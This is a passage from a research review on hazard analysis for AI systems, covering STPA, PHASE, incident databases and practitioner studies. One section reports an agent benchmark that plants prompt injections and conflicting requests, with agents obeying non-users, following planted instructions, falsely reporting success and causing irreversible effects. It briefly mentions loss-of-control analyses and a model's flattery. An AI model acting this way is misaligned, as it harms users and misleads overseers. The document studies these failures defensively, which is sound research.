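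Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, instead recorded every failure mode that applied to each of 499 incidents, from a list of 14. They don't report how many incidents had more than one, but the counts for the 14 failure modes add up to 557, 58 more than the number of incidents. If every incident had at least one failure mode, at most 58 of them (11.6%) had more than one. The number would be lower if some had three or more.

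The clearest examples are court cases in which a lawyer or litigant submitted information that a chatbot had made up. The researchers coded these cases as both hallucination, where a model presents falsehoods as fact, and improper use, because the person hadn't checked the output. They consider both failures necessary for the harm.

A harm with two failure modes is accumulated only if each failure was minor by itself. Li and colleagues did not record whether that was the case, so their data don't show that about one AI harm in nine is accumulated. Their collection also contains many incidents with a single obvious cause. Malicious use, mostly of fake images, video and voices, accounts for 198 of the 557 codes.

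The 11.6% figure may also be too low. The coders could record several failure modes, but they were looking for the issues that contributed "most proximally" to the harm, which favours the last thing to go wrong. They also worked from public reports and could not examine a product's components or controls. Without OpenAI's own explanation, an outsider would have seen that GPT-4o had started to flatter people, but not the reward signals, the missing launch test or the overruled testers, and would probably have coded only one failure.

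Harms that build up through repetition are even less likely to appear in incident reports. The databases that Li and colleagues used define an incident as a single event. Both research groups warn that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, are probably under-reported as a result.

To measure accumulated harm, a dataset would have to list every issue that contributed to an incident and record when each one began, whether the people responsible had judged it acceptable, and whether the harm would have happened without it. The investigators in Tempe published most of this information, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published some of it. The incident databases depend largely on news stories, which seldom contain it, so a better rule for coding incidents could not recover it from them.

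## What trials on AI systems and interviews with practitioners show

Hindsight is much less of a problem when researchers try a hazard analysis on a product that has not yet hurt anyone, but nobody knows which of the harms they predict are real. A long list of predicted harms may also contain none that requires a combination of problems that are each minor on their own.

### How PHASE was developed

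Rismani and colleagues built PHASE by applying ordinary STPA to three products and noting where they had to reinterpret it. They chose products that people use in different ways. A doctor decides how to respond to a sepsis alert, the insulin algorithm sets doses on its own, and artists use image generators to make storyboards. They also wanted developers they could work with closely. This was sensible for a first study, but companies whose departments rarely talk to each other may be less willing to take part, and small problems are most likely to go unnoticed in those companies.

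| Case | Main sources | Unsafe control actions reported |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | The developers' published paper and conversations with two people who built the system | 33 |
| Insulin dosing | Regular meetings over seven or eight months with two reinforcement learning researchers | 17 for the automatic delivery of insulin; no count for the other two boundaries |
| Storyboarding | Interviews with eight people who develop or evaluate image generators, and workshops with 15 artists | 47 |

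The lead author did the analyses and drew three control diagrams for each of the three products. She then checked the hazards against published research and with experts, and her co-authors reviewed the results. The researchers heard directly from users only in the storyboarding case. For the insulin system, they list what patients and their carers value, including autonomy and peace of mind, but the three people who did that analysis were all researchers.

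The researchers who developed the PHASE guideline tried the first version with students in a graduate course on the ethics of intelligent systems, and presented it at workshops and tutorials, including one at Stanford. The feedback helped them revise it. They write that the student pilot helped to "validate" PHASE, but they don't report how many students took part, how long the analysis took, what the students found or whether any two found the same hazards. So the pilots show that people outside the team could try the guideline, but they provide little evidence of how well it worked for them.

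The four affordances date from the first version of the paper. In the 2026 revision, Rismani and colleagues stress that STPA already provides system-level analysis. They claim only the adaptations for AI as their own: the search for social losses, the changing roles of components, and the scenarios in which a model outgrows its safeguards. These scenarios help with harms that build up through successive changes. The ability to catch harms from issues that interact at one moment comes mostly from STPA itself.

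The PHASE study had no comparison group to show which hazards a second team using another method, or the developers using their normal checks, would have listed for the same products. Nobody checked later whether the predicted harms had occurred. That would have been impossible for the sepsis and insulin systems, which were not yet in normal clinical use, but the public was already using image generators.

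The guideline's worked example shows how easily an analyst can miss a combination. It covers COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime, and gives two loss scenarios for one unsafe action, a judge entering incorrect information. In the first, the judge doesn't understand which data the software needs. In the second, the software returns a score without commenting on the quality of the data. The harm depends on both, since a data check could catch the judge's mistakes and would hardly be needed if judges made none. But the example lists them as separate entries, and a student copying the format would learn to keep them apart.

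The advice to limit the first control diagram to three or four controllers and controlled processes may have a similar effect. It makes the method much easier to learn. But the benefits assistant involves the legislature, four teams, the software and the claimants, so a diagram that small would have to leave out some of the people whose decisions combined.

### FMEA and STPA on the same product

The storyboarding analysis came from an earlier study, in which Rismani and colleagues applied both FMEA and STPA to image generators. They examined three stages: preparing the training data, combining the generator with its safety filters, and an artist's use of the finished product. The same person led all six analyses and spent 10 to 12 hours on each.

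| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the generator with filters | 14 | 16 |
| Use by an artist | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals are a coincidence and don't show that the methods are equally good. The researchers did not try to make either list complete, and a failure mode is a different unit from an unsafe control action. One person also did both analyses, so ideas from one could have carried over to the other.

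Both lists include obvious problems with filters, such as removing too much or too little, and a less obvious one that Rismani and colleagues had not seen discussed elsewhere. A filter meant to remove text in other languages might also remove new English words. Since new words often come from marginalised groups, the finished generator could then work worse for artists from those groups.

Only the STPA list included problems between teams. In one entry, the ethics and safety team sends its filtering requirements to the product team too late. Elsewhere in the analysis, the product team never sees the results of the filter that checks finished images, so it cannot learn that its settings are wrong. People who study only the model are unlikely to notice such problems, and companies seldom publish them.

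FMEA may still be able to find problems such as a late message between teams. For the training data, the analyst divided the work into six steps, each of which removed some kind of unwanted material, and asked how each step could fail. None of the steps was "agree on the requirements", so the analysis had no step under which to list a late message as a failure. An analyst who added that step would probably have found the same problem. STPA makes the omission less likely because the analyst has to draw the teams and the connections between them.

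The analyses did identify some harms that arise only when small issues combine. The best example is in the loss scenarios that Rismani and colleagues published with PHASE. In it, the ethics and safety team has too many reviews to do at once and misses its deadline. The product team goes ahead with old or default filters to meet its launch date, and harmful images get into the training data. The late review would do no damage if the product team waited, and default filters might be adequate for another product.

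FMEA produced one too. An artist picks an image that could harm a particular audience, and the listed cause is that the safety filters didn't work properly. The row combines a fault in the product with a person's failure to notice it. FMEA scores each row by multiplying ratings from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. An analyst can score a combination this way only after writing it down as its own row.

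Rismani and colleagues checked their findings against the published literature. If other researchers had already described a problem, such as adult images getting past a filter, the team took this as a sign that the analysis was sound. If nobody had, the team reported the problem as possibly new. Both conclusions are reasonable, but together they mean that no result of the check could have counted against either method. The team also notes that every unsafe control action for the training data was linked to at least one hazard, which is true of any unsafe control action by definition.

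They accept that thorough validation is hard when the predicted failures have not happened yet, which was fair in 2023. Image generators have now been in public use for years, so someone could check which of the 94 entries came true and which real harms appear on neither list.

### Frontier models and a delivery drone

Other researchers have since applied STPA to more capable AI systems. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* both examine AI agents that work inside the company that developed them. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) turns STPA into a set of prompts that help an analyst think of ways people could lose control of an AI system. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to reinforcement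 learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and tries it on a simulated drone.

| Study | Who did the analysis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* | One researcher | 18 hazards, one of which he pursued through four unsafe actions |
| *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* | Four researchers, none employed by an AI developer | Eight hazards from STPA, plus findings from two other methods |
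| Barrett and colleagues | Five members of an AI governance taskforce | A list of prompts, tried on an intelligence agency's use of AI agents to monitor chats |
| Senczyszyn and colleagues | Researchers at a university, a company and a US Army command | Three hazards, with loss scenarios to be found by experiment |

These studies are mostly demonstrations, and the researchers describe them that way. Only the drone study involved running the system. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* warns that other analysts using the same public sources could plausibly have produced different control structures and hazards.

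In that study, the clearest combinations were the patterns found with FRAM, such as correlated drift. The researchers also used STECA, an early-stage method related to STPA that checks whether a planned system of control is complete on paper. They applied it to AI companies' published safety frameworks and found about 50 gaps. For example, the documents describe rules limiting what an agent may access and mechanisms that enforce those rules, but they don't identify anyone responsible for keeping the rules up to date as exceptions accumulate. Code reviewers later in the process check one change at a time, so they would not see the total effect.

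This harm builds up through successive changes, and the analysts found it by asking the routine question of who looks after this rule. They add that the companies may well have such a person and not have said so.

The STPA part of the study again shows how an analyst can separately list factors that cause harm together. One unsafe action is a safety team stopping an agent too late, and the possible causes include a late warning and a slow decision. Suppose the warning takes 30 minutes to reach the team, the decision takes another 20, and the damage becomes irreversible after 40. A reviewer could approve each delay because either alone fits within the 40 minutes. Only someone who adds them up will see that the team is always ten minutes late.

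Barrett and colleagues discuss how a control system can degrade gradually until control is lost, which is one way small issues can accumulate into harm. However, they limited their framework to a simple arrangement in its operating phase. They say it does not yet fully cover systems with several AI agents, systems with no single controller, or controllers that are part human and part AI. Many harms that accumulate between teams would occur in systems with no single controller.

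Senczyszyn and colleagues take a different approach because nobody can draw a useful control diagram of the inside of a neural network. Their drone has to cross a forest and deliver a package without coming within 25 centimetres of an obstacle. They train the software on the whole flight but test it separately on three stages: take-off and navigation, avoiding obstacles, and landing. To find loss scenarios, they vary conditions such as sensor noise, slow controls, wind and fog, and look for patterns in the failures.

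A test like this can directly find failures that occur only when disturbances combine. A drone might cope with either a moderate wind or a slight sensor delay alone, but hit a tree when it faces both. The number of combinations rises quickly, though. Seven disturbances at five levels each make 78,125, which is one reason the researchers concentrate their tests on the most critical conditions.

Testing the stages separately could also hide how errors in one stage affect the next. In the obstacle test, the drone always starts at a fixed distance from the obstacle. On a real flight, its speed and position would depend on the previous stage, so a small navigation error could make the next stage harder. It would be sensible to add some complete flights under the same disturbances.

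### Language models as assistants

Writing loss scenarios is slow, so researchers have asked language models to help. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, a model suggested scenarios for each unsafe action, and a second copy of the model sorted them into general types. The researchers also used models to check source documents. They reviewed the output themselves and warn that a model's suggestions can skew which scenarios people consider.

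Sorting scenarios by type could be a particular problem for accumulated harms. "Slow decision" and "late warning" are both sensible types, but a scenario that depends on both has no obvious place. If the model puts it under one of them, the summary omits the combination. It would probably help to ask the model to group scenarios with several causes separately.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* suggests that a structured method would let language models take over more of the analysis from human experts. This is plausible, since filling in a table of unsafe actions is repetitive work with clear instructions. Models might be even more useful for considering pairs of loss scenarios, which people hardly attempt. The sepsis system could have up to 165 loss scenarios, which make 13,530 pairs. At a minute per pair, a person would need over five working weeks to consider them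 all, and a model could do it much faster.

Analysts would then have to check the results, and if the model wrongly flagged 1% of the pairs, they would have about 135 false leads to investigate. Checking pairs could also miss a harmful combination of three problems if each pair looks harmless, as in the benefits assistant, and the same list makes about 735,000 groups of three. A model can therefore make a wide search practical, but analysts would still need a way to decide which combinations to investigate.

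Reinforcement learning is another automated option besides language models. Senczyszyn and colleagues mention that Chang, Kwon and Kwon used it to improve the search for loss scenarios in conventional STPA.

### What practitioners thought of the methods

For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people from six companies. All of the participants assessed or managed the social and ethical risks of machine learning as part of their work. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers. Most interviews lasted about an hour. The interviewer spent around five minutes explaining FMEA, using a car tyre as an example, and five explaining STPA, using a new surgical technique. The interviewer and participant then discussed each method for about ten minutes.

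Many of the problems practitioners described allow small issues to accumulate. One product manager asked who should check whether a dataset represents the right people when a research team builds it and several product teams use it. A research scientist said it was very hard to get people to write down a model of an entire machine learning system. Reviewers who found a problem often had no authority over the team that could fix it.

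Incentives made this worse. Companies rewarded product teams for launches, and at some companies risk reviews were optional. One researcher imagined a product team's reply to a proposed fix: "this is nice, but it doesn't align with how I'm being measured". Problems can build up even when a team isn't careless, if it treats each minor issue as less urgent than the next launch.

The participants liked the structure both methods offered. They found FMEA useful for working through a product's functions and failures, but thought it covered too little of how people interact with the product. Several liked that STPA starts with the people affected and what they could lose. One researcher valued STPA for showing several points at which someone could intervene, which is necessary for addressing an accumulated harm.

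Participants also saw serious obstacles. A product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" and thought companies might have to hire a new type of person. Others worried that a diagram of control and feedback would oversimplify social relationships, or wondered how to analyse a general-purpose model with no fixed use. STPA seemed harder to introduce than FMEA because its ideas were less familiar and it needed more cooperation between teams. Participants were interested in trying STPA only if they first saw concrete evidence that it worked.

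The interviews can't provide that evidence, because no participant was an expert in safety engineering and they based their opinions on a few minutes' explanation. There was also too little time to get proper feedback on loss scenarios, the only step in which an STPA analyst can connect several people's mistakes. The practitioners therefore approved of the general approach and the earlier steps, but their approval is almost no evidence that they could use STPA to find combinations of mistakes.

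Rismani and colleagues also cite a smaller study by Martelaro and colleagues, who interviewed eight practitioners and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning, partly because teams lacked incentives and underestimated the work. Rismani and colleagues found similar obstacles inside companies in their larger study, but were more hopeful about the methods. Rismani is also the lead author of the comparison of FMEA and STPA and of the PHASE paper, so these three studies are not independent support for PHASE.

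### Google's experience

In 2021, Google described a pilot in which it applied STPA to its own services. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, two engineers worked on it part-time for five months. They found serious defects, and Google thought that doing the analysis at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

This is the most practical evidence so far, because a company used the method on its own systems, with full access to them, and connected the results to real incidents. But it concerns the reliability of ordinary software. The engineers may also have known about the incidents when they judged what an earlier analysis would have prevented. The summary doesn't give the number of incidents the analysis would have missed, so readers can't tell whether it would have prevented four out of five or four out of fifty.

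The pilot also gives a more realistic idea of how much work an analysis takes. If part-time meant half-time, the two engineers together worked the equivalent of about five full-time months, or roughly 800 hours. The STPA of the image generator took 30 to 36 hours for its three stages, not counting the interviews and workshops. The two systems may differ greatly in size, but the published AI analyses are probably much shallower than a company would need before relying on one.

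A company like Google can justify that if it prevents four major incidents. A small company might do better to start with the losses it most wants to avoid, or with the links between two teams that rarely speak. Rismani and colleagues sensibly suggest that each team do an FMEA of its own process and that someone with a view of the whole product do the STPA. They would start with the STPA, because relationships between parts are often harder to change later than the parts themselves.

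### Estimating what the analysts missed

These trials are good evidence that people can apply STPA to very different AI products and use it to find plausible scenarios, some involving several teams. The trials can't show what share of the real hazards an analyst finds, because nobody knows the total, so an analysis with 47 entries might have covered nearly all of them or missed most.

Two analysts could examine the same product independently and use the overlap between their lists to make a rough estimate of how many hazards they both missed, without waiting for harms to happen. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. If one analyst finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60. Together they have found 50, so about ten are missing.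 Rismani and colleagues already recommend that several analysts compare their lists, so this would take little extra work.

The estimate is least reliable for accumulated harms. Suppose a product has 50 simple hazards, each of which an analyst has an 80% chance of finding, and 50 combinations, each with a 10% chance. On average, two analysts would each find 40 simple hazards and 5 combinations, and their lists would share 32 simple hazards and half a combination. The formula would then give a total of about 62, implying that the analysts had missed about five. They would actually have missed about 42, including about 40 combinations.

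The two analysts could reduce this error by estimating combinations separately, but an average overlap of half a hazard is far too small for that calculation. They would need many more analysts, or a product whose harmful combinations someone else already knew.

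## What controlled experiments and method comparisons show

No published experiment seems to have given analysts a product with known harmful combinations and counted how many they found. Some researchers have compared STPA with other methods to see whether analysts find more with it and whether they agree. Others have planted several problems in AI agents' tasks to see whether the problems together cause failures that they don't cause separately.

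### Nine lists from students

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) ran the best-controlled comparison, reported in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. They divided 21 engineering students in Stuttgart, most with little experience of safety analysis, into three groups of seven. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis (FTA), which works back from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. The groups analysed the software for train doors, a car's anti-lock brakes, and a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft. Each group used a different method on each system, so a strong group or an easy system could not favour one method throughout. Groups had two hours of training in each method, then up to two hours to agree on a list of safety requirements.

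| Average result | STPA | FMEA | FTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all the requirements listed | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of the types of requirement covered | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Time taken | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

On average, groups using STPA listed about 36% more requirements than groups using FMEA and took 23% longer. Both differences were statistically significant. The extra time probably explains only part of the difference in requirements.

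Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure "recall", which normally means the share of the right answers found. Here it was closer to a share of everything the groups wrote. The three averages add up to 100%, which can happen only if no two groups listed the same requirement or if the total counts shared requirements more than once. There was no list of real hazards to compare with, so a longer list scored higher even if some of its entries were trivial. The types of requirement came partly from Leveson's own classification of control problems, which may have favored STPA. The whole comparison rests on nine lists, three for each method.

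FTA came last, although it is the only one of the three methods designed to search for combinations of events. This ranking provides little evidence about accumulated harms, because the researchers counted requirements without recording whether any of them dealt with several problems at once. A group that found one important combination with FTA could have scored lower than a group that listed three simple faults with STPA.

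The results were less clear-cut with experienced participants in Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues' *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*. In three one-day workshops in 2021, eight or nine people from the industry tried four methods on driverless haul trucks, automated underground coal cutting, or a remotely controlled coal plant. The methods were STPA, a version of FMEA, a general hazard discussion called HAZID, and SAfER, which examines how operators make decisions. The researchers concluded that the methods "identified similar information" and that none was enough by itself. Participants rated the overall effectiveness of all four between 3.70 and 3.96 out of 5, with STPA second at 3.83. They liked STPA's control diagram but found STPA the hardest method to learn.

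This is weak evidence that the methods are equally good. Each group used all four methods on the same system in one day, with STPA last, so ideas from the earlier sessions could carry over. Each session lasted about 75 minutes, and the ratings exclude the haul truck workshop because its final surveys were missing. But the workshops show that STPA's lead among students may not appear when practitioners get a short introduction to it.

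### Agreement between analysts

A long list is less useful if another competent analyst would have written a very different one. In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) tested STPA, Net-HARMS and EAST-BL. In EAST-BL, analysts consider what would happen if the links between people, tasks and information broke. To measure reliability, the researchers had participants use the methods twice and compared each person's two sets of results. To measure validity, they compared participants' results with a reference analysis treated as correct.

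People listed the most risks with STPA, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity, with no significant differences between them. Longer lists from STPA are therefore not evidence of more accurate ones.

The group's usual score for such comparisons is a correlation that takes account of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship. The researchers regard 0.2 as weak, 0.5 as moderate and 0.8 as strong. Suppose there are 100 possible risks and the reference analysis includes 20 of them. An analyst also lists 20, but only ten match. That makes 10 hits, 10 misses, 10 false alarms and 70 correct rejections, and the score is

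(10 × 70 − 10 × 10) ÷ √(20 × 20 × 80 × 80) = 0.375.

An analyst with a weak to moderate score may have missed half of the risks, and half of the risks they listed may be false alarms.

The score also depends on the reference analysis being right. When Dallat and colleagues asked experts to re-examine the false alarms in their test of Net-HARMS, the experts thought some might be credible risks. An analyst would lose marks for noticing an unusual combination that the reference missed.

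The same research group also tested methods for explaining past accidents. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), 30 safety practitioners analysed the death in Tempe twice, four weeks apart, using CAST and two other methods. The researchers gave them the contributing factors, so with CAST they only had to assign 17 factors to the right links in a ready-made control structure and classify each one. Even so, they reproduced an average of 54% of their own answers in the second round. When the researchers compared ten of the analysts with one another, the typical match was 57% for CAST and 42% for each of the other methods.

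One of those other methods, AcciMap, gives the best indication of how well people agree about combinations. Analysts place each factor at a level, from the equipment up to government, and then draw lines between the factors that affected each other. When they repeated the analysis, they reproduced 76% of their own placements but only 36% of their own lines. Between analysts, the typical match was 57% for placements and 27% for lines. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since there were eight levels to choose from but 666 possible pairs among the 37 factors. Even this agreement came from analysts who had a finished investigation to work from, which someone analysing a new product would not have.

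Pooling several analysts' lists helped in Dallat and colleagues' test, but *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* warns that pooling unreliable analyses adds false alarms as well as hits. A company that pools its analysts' lists therefore needs a way to check the results, such as running the product under the suspected combination of small issues.

### Regulators try STPA

The students in Stuttgart were beginners working on simplified systems. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a more realistic exercise for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The participants were about 20 specialists from the FAA, the European and Brazilian aviation regulators, the UN's aviation agency and NASA. More than 80% had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment.

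The specialists learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already gone through the standard analyses. Afterwards, the organisers revealed in-service problems that neither the specialists nor the original analysts had known about. This order greatly reduces hindsight bias. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, the specialists found real flaws in design, requirements and operation that the original teams had overlooked. In the final survey, every participant who answered thought STPA added something to current practice, and they recommended making it part of safety assessments.

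However, the report doesn't give the number of known problems or the number the specialists missed. No second group re-examined the same systems using the standard methods, and a fresh team of experienced people might have found new flaws with any method. An independent count would have been particularly useful because Thomas co-wrote the STPA Handbook and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors.

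Most survey participants thought STPA would catch the problems behind the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes more reliably than current methods. This is much weaker evidence, because they already knew what had gone wrong and some had missed part of the discussion about it.

None of these studies scores combined hazards separately. The aviation specialists said that STPA reveals interactions that other methods can overlook, but Thomas and Van Houdt don't count the interactions. The comparisons also provide little evidence about AI products. The Stuttgart systems were conventional controllers, and the mining workshops used general descriptions of automation. The car in Tempe relied on AI, but the analysts were explaining its crash, not looking for hazards beforehand. The comparison of FMEA and STPA on image generators involved AI, but one person carried out both analyses.

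### Four hazards in an agent's tasks

A test called BACKDROP, published in September 2026, shows what happens when several problems meet in an AI system. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, gave AI agents 618 everyday tasks in a simulated set of nine apps, such as paying colleagues or changing a password. They planted up to four hazards:

- **Authority.** Someone other than the user asks for a change to the task. For example, a friend emails a different password from the one the user chose.
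- **Injection.** A record contains an instruction to do something else, such as a fake email from the payment app that asks for the new password.
- **Boundary.** Someone asks for an action in an app that the task doesn't require. For example, another friend wants the agent to text them the password.
- **Fault.** A payment or other change returns an error that doesn't reveal whether it went through.

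Each task had a clean version, one version for each suitable hazard alone, and a version with all of those hazards together. Lia and Dipta ran 16 models on the resulting 3,678 variants. The average pass rate fell from 69.5% on the clean versions to 31.3% on the combined ones. The strongest models lost the most. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, fell from 96.6% to 56.0%.

This is weaker evidence of accumulation than it first appears, because the authority hazard alone reduced the average pass rate to 37.7%, and adding the other three lowered it by only about six more points. When each of the other hazards was planted alone, the pass rates were 53.6% for boundary, 56.6% for fault and 62.8% for injection.

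Together, the four hazards lowered the average pass rate by 38.2 points, less than the 67.3-point sum of their separate drops. Some overlap is inevitable because a task can't fail twice. But if the hazards had acted independently, the average pass rate would still have been only 21.4%, lower than the actual 31.3%. Lia and Dipta infer that the hazards often break the same tasks. Four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, did better with all four hazards than with the authority hazard alone. Perhaps several odd requests at once made them more cautious, though Lia and Dipta didn't test this.

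### Which failures come from the combination

A pass rate can't show whether combined hazards cause new kinds of failure, so Lia and Dipta also looked for seven specific failures, such as following the wrong person's instructions. For each failure in a combined run, they checked the runs of the same task with one hazard at a time. They attributed the failure to a single hazard if exactly one of those runs had the same failure (60% of failures in combined runs), to no single hazard if more than one did (21.1%), and counted it as an interaction between hazards if none did (18.9%).

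Lia and Dipta describe the 18.9% as an upper bound, and it could be much too high because agents don't behave the same way every time. If an agent follows the friend's email half the time, whatever else is in its inbox, then each time it does so in a combined run, there is a 50% chance that it didn't in the matching run with the authority hazard alone. This would be counted as an interaction even though the other hazards had no effect. The rule also leaves out the clean run. Agents wrongly reported success in 27.4% of clean runs, so some of the failures counted as interactions may happen without any hazard.

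How often each failure occurred is a better guide, because chance differences between individual runs largely cancel out:

| Failure | Clean | Highest rate with one hazard | All hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly reports success | 27.4% | 59.3% | 61.4% |
| Mishandles an unclear error | 0% | 49.7% | 48.9% |
| Obeys someone other than the user | 0% | 43.1% | 36.5% |
| Causes irreversible effects outside the task | 1.5% | 25.2% | 20.0% |
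| Makes changes in an app the task doesn't need | 0.5% | 24.5% | 17.9% |
| Follows a planted instruction | 0% | 11.1% | 10.1% |
| Stops without reporting back | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

Five of the seven failures occurred less often with all four hazards than with the worst single hazard, and the other two occurred only slightly more often. These averages could still hide tasks in which two hazards make each other worse. To find them, the researchers would need to repeat each run many times and test the hazards in pairs and threes. The four hazards have 16 possible combinations, counting the case with none, and BACKDROP covers six of them.

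BACKDROP also doesn't test the central claim that individually minor problems can add up to harm. The authority hazard alone made agents fail about 42% of the tasks they would otherwise have passed, so it wasn't minor. The instructions also barred agents from asking anyone for confirmation. A real product could let the agent ask the user which password to use, which might prevent many of these failures.

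A better example of accumulation comes from a run with only one planted hazard. The user wanted to send $200 to each of eight coworkers. The first payment, to Alex, went through but returned an error. On one attempt, Claude Sonnet 5 checked the payment history, saw the $200 payment and moved on. On another, it paid Alex again without checking. This emptied the user's balance, so the agent charged the last payment to the user's card. Both attempts passed all eleven of the task's checks, which tested who had received money and whether each payment was $200, but not whether anyone had been paid twice.

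Lia and Dipta count this as a single hazard, but the harm required an unclear error message, an agent that tried again without checking, and an app that accepted the duplicate. Across all runs with only this hazard in which agents mishandled the error, the app refused the repeated action in 51.2%, and the action took effect a second time in 41.3%. The team responsible for the agent could therefore see many careless retries that did no damage. An analyst using STPA could have found the problem by asking when "send the payment" is unsafe, since one answer is when the payment has already gone through.

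### The missing experiment

To measure whether analysts can find accumulated harms, researchers would need a product whose harmful combinations they already knew. They could build the benefits assistant with about ten planted combinations, including the old copy, missing link and changed law, and test every version to confirm which ones cause harm. The product should also contain some serious single faults and some combinations that look dangerous but prove harmless in testing. Without the harmless combinations, teams could score well by calling every combination dangerous.

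The researchers would then randomly assign teams of people who work on AI products to one of three approaches:

- Each member reviews one component, and the team submits the separate findings.
- Each member reviews one component, and the team then meets to discuss how the findings might combine, without using any particular method.
- The team does an STPA or PHASE analysis with an experienced facilitator.

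Every team would get the same documents and the same total time, including training. Some teams would meet without a method, because comparing STPA only with separate reviews would not show whether a benefit came from STPA or from getting people to talk.

Judges who don't know which approach a team used would score its findings for detection and prevention. A team would get credit for detection only if it named every necessary condition and the resulting harm. Listing "old copy" and "missing link" separately would not count. To score prevention, the researchers would make the team's recommended changes and run the product again. A team could then get credit for a safeguard that works against a combination it never foresaw, in line with Leveson's lifeboat argument. The researchers should also test any unexpected findings before calling them false alarms.

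The experiment would have to be larger than the one in Stuttgart. Suppose component review finds 10% of the combinations and STPA finds 30%. If the product contained one combination, researchers would need about 62 teams per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using the usual 5% limit on false positives. With ten combinations, they would need about 12 teams per method, assuming a correlation of 0.1 between one team's successes. At four people per team, comparing the two methods would then take 96 participants.

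Researchers could use the same product to test the other forms of accumulation. They could give the teams a series of small updates and record when each team first asks for a new safety test. For repeated harms, the teams would have to estimate how many people would be affected.

Someone with no stake in either method should choose which faults to plant. A supporter of STPA might choose missing feedback links, which a control diagram is designed to reveal, while a sceptic might choose faults that a component test would detect. Even a neutral person can plant only combinations of faults that someone has already thought of, and these may be easier to find than the ones that surprise a company in practice.

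A company could avoid this problem by using its own past failures, preferably ones it never made public. It would give teams the design documents as they stood before the failure and reveal the outcome only after the teams had finished. The FAA's exercise worked much like this, but it lacked a comparison group and a published count of what each team found and missed.

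## Tracing a combined harm to the people responsible

Finding a harmful combination does little good unless someone removes part of it, and it is often unclear who should. Each contributor may have played only a small part, for a good reason, and may sincerely think the problem is someone else's responsibility.

### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or everyone together, and he thinks both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He would judge each official separately, on whether their action helped cause the outcome and whether they acted knowingly and freely.

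Thompson examined officials' excuses again in *Designing Responsibility* (2017). One is that somebody else would have done the same, which is often true in a large organisation, where employees are replaceable. But if this excuses one employee, it also excuses every possible replacement, and then nobody is responsible. Ignorance is a better excuse, within limits. An oil executive could not have foreseen the exact mistake a drilling team would make, but should have known that rewarding speed makes such mistakes more likely. The same standard suits accumulated harms. A manager who rewards teams only for launching on time can't predict which minor issues will combine, but can expect unfixed issues to pile up.

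Even so, Thompson accepts that after everyone has received a fair share of the blame, the shares may add up to much less than the harm. That is true of the benefits office, where claimants lost a month's rent support although no team did anything worse than misfile some complaints.

In *Accountability in a computerized society*, Nissenbaum (1996) applied the idea to software and counted many hands as one of four barriers to accountability. The other three were treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it. Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues (2022) argue in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that machine learning adds more hands. Different people may frame the problem, choose the data, select the model and monitor it, and they often start from a model that another company trained. A bias can enter with the dataset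 and grow during model selection, so that no single stage accounts for all of it. Cooper and colleagues still think people can meet the technical challenge of tracing such harms.

The people involved in a combined harm may not see any need to trace it. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers about the harms their work might enable. Engineers divide most software into modules, self-contained parts each of which they can work on without knowing the details of the others. This saves a great deal of effort, but many participants had also come to think their responsibility ended where their module did.

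One engineer had built translation demos from existing open-source components. He didn't take full responsibility for the underlying framework, because he hadn't built it. He knew the translations could be biased, but expected the next engineer to know that too, and thought the final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. Another participant compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer turns the pipes into gun barrels. Widder and Nafus took these remarks as sincere descriptions of how the work is organised. If the client assumes that the supplier has dealt with bias, nobody deals with it. The researchers found participants partly through their own contacts, so the study can't show how common this is, but it explains how harms can go unaddressed even when the people involved are careful.

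### From the harm back to a role

When an analyst uses PHASE to trace a misdiagnosis on the sepsis ward, Rismani and colleagues expect each source of the problem to produce a different finding. A gap in the training data shows up as a missing feedback link, a badly trained model as an inadequate rule for raising alarms, and a misread alarm as a flaw in the doctor's mental model. A combined harm produces more than one of these findings.

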